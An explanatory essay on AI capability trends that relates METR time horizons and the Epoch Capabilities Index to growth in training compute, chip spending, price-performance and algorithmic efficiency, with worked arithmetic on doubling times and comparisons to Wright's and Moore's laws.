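# How growth in compute and spending produces steady AI capability doubling times

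## Doubling times and the measures of AI capability behind them

AI models have improved at a surprisingly regular pace. The best-known record comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its measure is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. That time rose from two seconds for a leading model in 2019 to nearly two hours for one in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months.

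Over the same years, AI companies rapidly increased their spending, bought more and better chips, and found training methods that need fewer calculations for the same result. One explanation for the regular pace is that these inputs grew exponentially and each doubling produced about the same gain in capability. If so, the doubling time depends partly on spending and could change when spending does. Testing this explanation requires a little arithmetic and a fairly precise understanding of what the capability metrics measure.

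### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double, which stays constant only if the growth is exponential. A quantity with a doubling time of $T$ months grows each year by the factor

$$g = 2^{12/T}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad T = \frac{12}{\log_2 g}.$$

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year, compared with 8 for one that doubles every four months. After three years, the first is about 35 times its starting size and the second is 512 times.

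On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1 minute is as far from 10 minutes as 10 minutes is from 100. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is getting shorter.

Doubling only makes sense for a quantity with a real zero and a real unit, such as dollars, minutes or arithmetic operations. A model that scores 80% on an exam is not twice as capable as one that scores 40%, and the last few points may be far harder to gain than the first forty. Most AI tests produce scores like these. A large part of the appeal of METR's measure is that it is in minutes.

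### How METR measures the time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. An agent is a model plus the software that lets it run commands and use tools. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first assembled 170 tasks and timed people doing them. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes a person about three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a trading tool to run on graphics chips takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the average on a log scale. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21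 tasks themselves.

AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

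Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls with task length, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero, so the probability is one half. The curve is symmetrical on the log scale, so an agent that has a 50% horizon of one hour and succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks should succeed on 20% of five-hour tasks. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, but they doubled at almost the same pace.

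Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. They got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A rougher estimate from just two OpenAI models is similar. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or between eleven and twelve doublings in a little over six years. This rate is slightly faster than the fitted line's because o3 was above the trend.

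Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the method does not use release dates to estimate any model's horizon, so the exponential trend is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was around two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

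### Seven months, or four, or three

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time now depends a good deal on the trend line's start date.

| Fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4× |
| Time Horizon 1.1, joined to older estimates for models before 2023 | 196 days | 3.6× |
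| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

People quote these doubling times without their dates. For instance, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the fit for models since 2023.

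Some of the speed-up is probably real, since the trend steepened around 2024. AI may also have begun to speed up its own development since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that effect. Newsroom America summarizes the result as AI possibly doubling the pace of progress there, though METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible readings. But part of the speed-up in the table comes from a change in the tasks used to measure it. On the old tasks, the fitted doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, after it had published the figures in the table.

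Nguyen and Fithian found another distortion in how METR measures time horizons. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian let the relation take other shapes and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near 4 minutes in 2023, and the leading models had reached an hour or more by early 2025, so they passed through this easier range during the same years in which progress looks fast. It is unclear how much of the steepening this explains, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth is exponential.

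The doubling time is still far more reliable than any single time horizon, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but does not change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more vulnerable to an error that grows with task length. People were timed completing only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In a note on the measure's limits, one of the original paper's main authors at METR conceded that a consistent misjudgement of long tasks could distort the apparent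 acceleration in 2025.

Long tasks are increasingly important for measuring AI capability, because few tasks in METR's suite are still hard for the best models. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes almost every task, a few failures determine where its success curve crosses 50%. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing suite.

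*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgement. For example, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

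The exponential trend is best established for tasks that can be scored automatically, and for these it seems to hold on different tests. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's approach to a separate machine-learning benchmark and found a doubling time of 4.8 months for models from 2023 to February 2026. This is close to METR's doubling time for the same period, although the time horizons themselves were quite different (38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, against METR's 12). For tasks that involve using a computer visually, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

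### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader measure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Any one benchmark is informative only for a while, since early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, got round this by exploiting overlap. If some models have taken both an easy test and a harder one, their results show how far apart the two tests lie, and models that took only one of them can go on the same scale. The formula is

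$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ a measure of how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses neither dates nor computing power, yet the best models at each date rose along a roughly straight line, at 0.55 units a year. (The published index applies the same method with rescaled numbers.)

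These units have no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of one particular benchmark, and with another choice every score would shift by the same amount. Differences between scores carry information and ratios don't, so an ECI score has no doubling time. To get one, Ho and colleagues compared their scores with METR's horizons and found a fairly tight relation (an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit):

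$$h = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

Each extra unit of capability corresponds to a horizon about 40 times longer. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold annually and doubles about every four months. The main text of their paper rounds this to five months.

A straight ECI line implies a constant doubling time only if the number 3.69 stays constant. If this number is $a$ and capability rises by $c$ units a year, the doubling time in years is $\ln 2 / (ac)$. If $a$ rose gradually from 3.69 to 5 while the ECI kept climbing at the same rate, the doubling time would fall from four months to three, but the ECI alone would not show the change.

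There are two reasons to expect some drift between METR's time horizons and broad indices of ability. Because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, the same gain in ability adds more doublings at some horizons than at others. Companies also specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images. If companies generally turned towards coding, METR's horizons would presumably lengthen faster than a broad index would rise.

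Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, casts further doubt by converting ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80% reliability and comparing them with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal use of AI. The converted horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. The comparison doesn't cleanly test the link between the two measures, because it also switches from tidy benchmark tasks to messy office work, on which METR's own studies find models weaker. A constant 33-fold gap also wouldn't change the doubling time. However, Naam observes that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. This bears directly on the doubling time, though four months at one company is thin evidence.

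### The inputs

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Experimental compute* is the number of operations used in research runs to test ideas, not to train the final model or serve users. *Price-performance* is the computing power that a dollar buys; when it doubles, the same budget pays for twice as many operations.

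*Algorithmic efficiency* is the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen since a reference date. If $10^{24}$ FLOP now achieve what took $10^{25}$ at that date, efficiency has risen tenfold. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency depend on a measure of capability, so they share that measure's faults. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who uses four times the compute with methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute, and should get a model about as capable as one trained with the old methods on twelve times the compute.

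METR and Epoch AI both plot AI capability against time. Over the years they cover, budgets grew and chips and methods improved, so a line fitted to dates cannot show whether the steady pace is a property of AI or a result of how fast these inputs grew.

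## How exponential inputs give a constant doubling time

Effective compute links the inputs to the capability they produce. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume only that a model's time horizon depends smoothly on the effective compute behind it. If $Y$ is the horizon, $C$ is training compute (no longer capability, as in the ECI formula) and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, then

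$$Y = F(A \times C)$$

for some function $F$. This is enough to work out how fast the horizon grows when the inputs do.

### The growth identity

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the growth rates of $A$ and $C$ add up to the growth rate of effective compute. How much of that growth reaches the horizon depends on how steeply $F$ rises. The *elasticity*, $\varepsilon$, is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, or equivalently the slope of $\ln Y$ against $\ln(AC)$. By the chain rule,

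$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} = \varepsilon\left(\frac{d\ln C}{dt} + \frac{d\ln A}{dt}\right).$$

The elasticity acts as a conversion factor between growth in inputs and growth in capability. The arithmetic is easiest in doublings per year. If compute doubles $n_C$ times a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles $n_A$ times, the horizon's doubling time in months is

$$T = \frac{12}{\varepsilon\,(n_C + n_A)}.$$

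Training compute is itself a product of what a developer spends on chips, the computing power each dollar buys, and how long the chips run. Its doublings therefore split in the same way:

$$n_C = n_{\text{spending}} + n_{\text{price-performance}} + n_{\text{run length}}.$$

Spending here has to mean the cost of buying the chips. The cost of renting them by the hour already rises with the length of the run, so including the length as a separate factor would count it twice.

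### A worked example

Suppose that each year spending grows by a factor of 2.5, chips give 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar, training runs get 14% longer, and algorithmic efficiency triples.

| Input | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 2.5× | 1.32 | 37% |
| Price-performance | 1.4× | 0.49 | 14% |
| Length of training runs | 1.14× | 0.19 | 5% |
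| **Training compute** | **4×** | **2.00** | **56%** |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 1.58 | 44% |
| **Effective compute** | **12×** | **3.58** | **100%** |

Whitfill and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.454 from two families of openly available models. Multiplying 3.58 by this elasticity gives 1.63 doublings a year. At that rate, the horizon grows about 3.1-fold annually and doubles every 7.4 months.

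These inputs are illustrative, and the result's closeness to METR's seven months is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 2.5 times a year, for the initial text-prediction phase of the largest models, to 10 times a year, for the whole training process. Replacing 3 with 2.5 gives a doubling time of 8 months, and replacing it with 10 gives 5 months.

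Researchers also often infer algorithmic efficiency from the trend it is supposed to explain. Whitfill and colleagues divided the growth rate of METR's horizons by the elasticity, subtracted the growth rate of compute, and attributed the remainder to algorithmic progress. Their estimate was about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. An estimate made this way always balances the equation, so the balance is not evidence that the explanation is right.

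### Which shapes of F keep the doubling time constant

If compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow exponentially, the horizon's doubling time is constant only if the elasticity is constant too. That requires $F$ to be a power law:

$$Y = k\,(AC)^{\varepsilon}.$$

With an elasticity of 0.454, each doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, whether the horizon starts at a minute or a day. Doubling the horizon therefore takes 4.6 times as much effective compute, and the doubling time stays constant only because the inputs grow exponentially.

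If $F$ is instead logarithmic, with $Y = a + b\ln(AC)$, each doubling of effective compute adds a fixed number of minutes to the horizon, so exponential inputs produce linear growth. A horizon that went from one hour to two in the first year would reach three hours in the second. The next doubling, from two hours to four, would take two years, and the one after that would take four.

The elasticity could also rise with scale, which would shorten doubling times even if inputs kept growing at the same rate. With the inputs in the table, the doubling time would be 11.2 months at an elasticity of 0.3 and 5.6 months at 0.6. A steeper METR trend since 2024 could therefore come from faster growth in inputs or from a higher elasticity, and the horizons alone do not show which.

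Whether $F$ is logarithmic or a power law depends partly on the scale used for capability. Ho and colleagues model their benchmark-based score as a logarithmic function of training compute, so each doubling of compute adds the same amount, about 0.12 units. But the horizon is an exponential function of that score, and the exponential of a logarithm is a power, so combining their two formulas gives a horizon proportional to compute raised to the power 0.62.

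An elasticity therefore means little without its scale. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the published ECI and get an elasticity of about 6.5. This does not conflict with 0.454, because the two numbers measure different things.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

People who study manufacturing costs ran into a similar problem decades ago. In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of aeroplane costs that gave rise to *Wright's law*, under which the cost of making one unit falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Under *Moore's law*, in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage every year, however much anyone produces. Making more of a product will therefore lower its cost sooner if Wright's law is correct, but not if Moore's law is.

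In 1979 Sahal pointed out that the two laws look identical if production grows exponentially. Let $y$ be the unit cost, $x$ cumulative production, $g$ its growth rate and $w$ the strength of learning. Then

$$y \propto x^{-w} \quad\text{and}\quad x \propto e^{gt} \quad\text{together give}\quad y \propto e^{-wgt},$$

so the cost falls at the steady rate $wg$, exactly as under Moore's law.

Solar panels are a good example. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses 41 years of data, during which cumulative production grew by about 37% a year and prices fell by about 11% a year. Equivalently, prices fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. Dividing the logarithmic rate of price decline (0.121) by that of production growth (0.318) gives a learning exponent of 0.38, the same as the paper's direct estimate.

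Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each law to the data up to some past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind, because production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially. They also tried a formula by the economist William Nordhaus that included both time and production, which fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. They took this as a sign of how hard it is to separate learning from progress from other sources.

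METR's trend line has the form of Moore's law, with capability plotted against the date, while the growth identity has the form of Wright's law, with effective compute in place of cumulative production. The analogy with Wright's law is only mathematical, since training a larger model is not the same as gaining experience from making many units. As long as inputs grow exponentially, both versions fit past data equally well, and their forecasts differ only when inputs leave that trend. Kwa and colleagues, who fitted METR's line, expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, partly offset by more investment in algorithms.

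In other technologies, inputs may not always set the pace of progress. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and co-authors on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents per year, had not grown exponentially.

### Accounting and causes

The growth identity is an accounting of how much each input contributes to the total, given $F$ and the growth rates. A stronger, causal claim is that if spending had grown more slowly, capability would also have grown more slowly, by a predictable amount.

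If spending stops growing, compute grows by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 4. The table shows how the effect on the doubling time depends on algorithmic progress. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the doubling time lengthens from 7.4 months to 11.7. But algorithmic progress may depend on experiments, which also need compute. If it slows in proportion to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the doubling time becomes about 22 months. Both assumptions fit the years of steady growth equally well.

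Economists have long done this kind of accounting for whole economies. Robert Solow measured how much growth came from more capital and labour and attributed the rest, now called the Solow residual, to technology. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the idea to the time people save by using AI for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It attributes 56% of the saving from better models to compute and 44% to algorithms, coincidentally the same split as in the worked example. The 44% is whatever compute does not explain, so it includes users getting better at working with the models.

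The main objection to a causal reading is that all the inputs have risen together. In the worked example, compute doubles 2.00 times a year, algorithmic efficiency 1.58 times and the horizon 1.63 times. An elasticity of 0.454 for both inputs reproduces the horizon's growth rate, but so does 0.81 for compute and zero for algorithms, or zero for compute and 1.03 for algorithms. More years of data with the same growth rates would not show which combination is right. Statisticians call such inputs *collinear*. The number of researchers and the amount spent on training data have probably grown as well, and could explain some of the horizon's growth.

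Multiplying $A$ by $C$ is also an assumption. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some major innovations save more compute in large models than in small ones, so growth in compute may account for much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean:

$$Y = \min(A, C) \times C.$$

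While $A$ is smaller than $C$, this equals $A \times C$ and fits the same data. But if compute stops growing, better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $C$.

Causation can also run the other way, because a better model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys the chips for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues think this is obviously already happening within AI companies, though they note that budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. A simple correlation between spending and capability would therefore probably exaggerate how much capability an extra dollar buys. Studies of Wright's law have the same problem, because a lower price can increase sales and therefore production.

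The steadiness of the trend counts a little against the idea that AI progress has come mainly from a feedback loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, such a loop produces exponential growth only in a borderline case, when a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by exactly 1%. The growth rate falls over time if the effect is weaker and rises if it is stronger. Exponential growth in outside inputs can produce a steady trend without this coincidence. However, a few years of noisy data could hardly distinguish a loop at the borderline from one slightly to either side of it.

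### Evidence that could separate the causes

One remedy is to compare models released at about the same time, since developers train models of very different sizes in any given year. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, adjusting for the developer and the period of release. Ten times the compute was enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Shared algorithmic progress over the whole period improved scores by as much as 7.5 times the compute would have, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. On this basis, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute.

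This is better evidence than a trend over time, because compute no longer rises in step with the date. But developers choose how much compute each model gets, and may well give more to designs they expect to succeed. Compute also leaves much unexplained. Even after allowing for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient at turning compute into scores as those at the 10th. If the efficient models were also systematically larger or smaller, the estimated effect of compute would be wrong.

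Another approach is to hold the algorithms fixed by comparing models from a single family, which a developer trained by the same methods at several sizes. Differences in capability within the family should then come mostly from compute. Ho and colleagues did this with three families of Meta's Llama models. Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that the horizon followed something close to a power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some flattening at the top. These comparisons measure the direct return on training compute, but not how much algorithmic progress would have slowed if companies had had less compute for experiments.

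To isolate compute's effect on capability, the most useful evidence would be a change in compute unrelated to how promising AI looked. Smooth growth is much less informative, because Lafond and colleagues show mathematically that the effect of production growth on cost can be estimated more precisely the more that growth has fluctuated. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses wartime demand as a similar outside influence on production. In AI, a chip shortage that hit some developers much harder than others might serve the same purpose, if the shortage did not depend on how good their models were.

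AI companies could also run the experiment themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute, and measuring how much progress each team makes. This would be expensive, but AI agents could stand in for some of the human researchers. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

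## Compute growth split into spending, cheaper chips and allocation

Training compute has grown at least as fast as the fourfold annual rate in the worked example. In 2024 Epoch AI reported that it had grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, gives the newest estimate. For frontier language models, defined as the five largest by training compute at any time, it estimates growth of 5 times a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), which is a doubling every 5.2 months.

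The horizon's doubling time changes only a little across this range. With the other numbers in the worked example unchanged, growth of 4x, 5x or 6x a year gives a doubling time of 7.4, 6.8 or 6.3 months, respectively.

The record is weakest for recent models, because companies publish little about them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models, which companies don't release for others to run, are limited after early 2025.

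### What a training run costs

A training run doesn't use up the chips it runs on, so its cost depends on how much of their price to count. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, counted the value that the chips lost during the run. They assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve, or about 28% in the first year. The hardware cost is then roughly

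$$\text{value of one chip at the start} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8{,}760} \times 0.32,$$

where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the continuous annual rate at which the value falls. The value of a chip includes its share of the servers and networking. Cottier and colleagues then added the cost of electricity.

Cottier and colleagues applied this to 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. To check the result, they priced training runs at what cloud companies charge to rent chips. These costs were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same pace, 2.5-fold a year. Google's own chips are a larger source of uncertainty, because Google doesn't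 sell them and the researchers had to estimate their cost. Without the models trained on those chips, growth was about threefold a year.

By this method, training GPT-4 cost \$40 million, although buying the hardware cost about \$800 million. The \$40 million also leaves out research staff. For four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in more depth, staff pay made up 29 to 49% of the total development cost, and energy only 2 to 6%.

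Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. The 2.4-fold estimate probably differs partly because it covers different models and years.

### Which factor did most of the work

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year, according to Epoch AI, so price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. The improvement comes in jumps, with price-performance nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to more than half of new spending.

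Multiplying the growth in training costs by the growth in price-performance gives 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute. This shows roughly how the growth divides between higher spending and better price-performance, but it is not an independent check, because a run's cost and its compute both depend on how many chip-hours it used.

Some of the extra cost comes from running the chips for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves a factor of 2.5 a year for growth in the cost of the hardware a run occupies. Cottier and colleagues found the same growth rate for the purchase price of that hardware.

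| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 2.5× | 1.32 | 55% |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 0.58 | 24% |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | 0.49 | 20% |
| **Training compute** | **5.2×** | **2.38** | **100%** |

Hardware spending therefore accounts for more than half of the growth. If spending is measured by rental cost, which also depends on how long the training run lasts, its share is about three quarters. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, larger clusters of chips have also been the most important driver since 2018. If hardware spending had stayed flat while the other two factors grew as they did, training compute would have grown about 2.1-fold a year.

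The numbers fit less well over the longer period that Cottier and colleagues studied. They assumed that price-performance improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Multiplied by spending growth of 2.4 times a year, that gives compute growth of about 3.4 times a year, well short of the estimated 4 to 5. Their price-performance figure leaves out the gains from less precise number formats, which let a chip do more operations per second. That probably explains some of the gap.

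Run length is the factor with the least room left to grow. Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs, but the share is only about a fifth when measured in doublings, since run length grew 1.4x a year and compute 4.8x in the same analysis. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall to 3.4x a year unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

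### Chips sold across the industry

Growth across the whole industry is slower. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold, led by sales of Nvidia's H100 chip. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

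These are sales of new chips, which add to the chips already in use. Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but its *Data Insights* reports growth of only 2.6-fold over the latest year. When sales grow at a steady rate, the growth rate of the total gradually approaches that rate, so the effect of the 2023 surge has taken a few years to fade.

Growth in the industry's new computing capacity can also be split into spending and price-performance. Epoch AI reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by the 1.49-fold improvement in price-performance gives 2.5, which matches the growth in new capacity. Measured in doublings, cheaper chips account for about 43% of this growth. They account for 24% of the growth in frontier training compute, because spending on frontier runs has risen faster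 than the cloud companies' capital spending.

### Why one training run can outgrow the industry

The compute used in a single training run depends on how much of the world's capacity goes to it, and for how long:

$$C = K \times s \times f \times L.$$

Here $K$ is the world's AI computing power, $s$ is the developer's share of it, $f$ is the fraction of the developer's chips used for the run, and $L$ is the length of the run. The formula assumes that developers keep their chips equally busy from year to year. If $s$, $f$ or $L$ rises, the run's compute grows faster than the industry's.

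Developers' shares of the world's computing power have been rising. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had about 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than its power capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in those two years, or roughly fourfold a year. The world's total about tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share was growing by about a third a year. Training runs are also becoming 1.4 times as long each year. Multiplying the growth in the world's total, OpenAI's share and run length gives 3 × 1.33 × 1.4 = 5.6, a little more than the measured growth in frontier training compute, without any rise in $f$.

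The leading developers can't increase their share of the world's AI compute indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers had less than half. In its illustration, two companies start with a combined share of 20%, which grows by a third each year and reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

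Competition for chips can also raise prices, so the same spending buys less compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and the hourly price rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, when demand was high and supply was tight. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If rents rise 30%, four times the money pays for only about three times as many hours on the same chips, though newer chips offset some of this.

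### Final runs, experiments and users

Developers use most of their compute for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI compared reports of OpenAI's total compute bill with estimates of what its released models cost to train, and concluded that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI spent about \$5 billion on compute for research and development that year, of which only about \$500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to testing ideas at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

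Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for the same pattern in MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations it took to train each company's released models, then converted those estimates into dollars using plausible rental prices and assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran.

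| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | \$5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | \$216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | \$141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, the imbalance is much greater than researchers had assumed for earlier models. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. OpenAI's figures imply a ratio of about ten, though they include research with no direct link to any released model.

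The compute used in a model's final training run can be a poor guide to how much a company spends on R&D compute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about \$5 billion in 2024 to a projected \$9 billion in 2025.

Serving users takes the remaining compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and users in 2025, whereas R&D had received the larger share in 2024. R&D compute must therefore have grown more slowly than the company's total. User demand may put more pressure on R&D's share. According to a summary of work by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the world's chips could process for users was growing 3 to 4 times a year, while demand was growing about 10 times a year. But serving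 users also brings in the revenue that pays for more chips.

### What a change in shares can do

A developer can put more compute into one use without spending more money by taking it from another. If a company raises the share of its R&D compute used for final training runs from 10% to 20%, its training compute doubles. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so this doubling equals about five months of ordinary growth. Moving all R&D compute into final runs would increase training compute only tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, and would leave none for the experiments that improve the next model.

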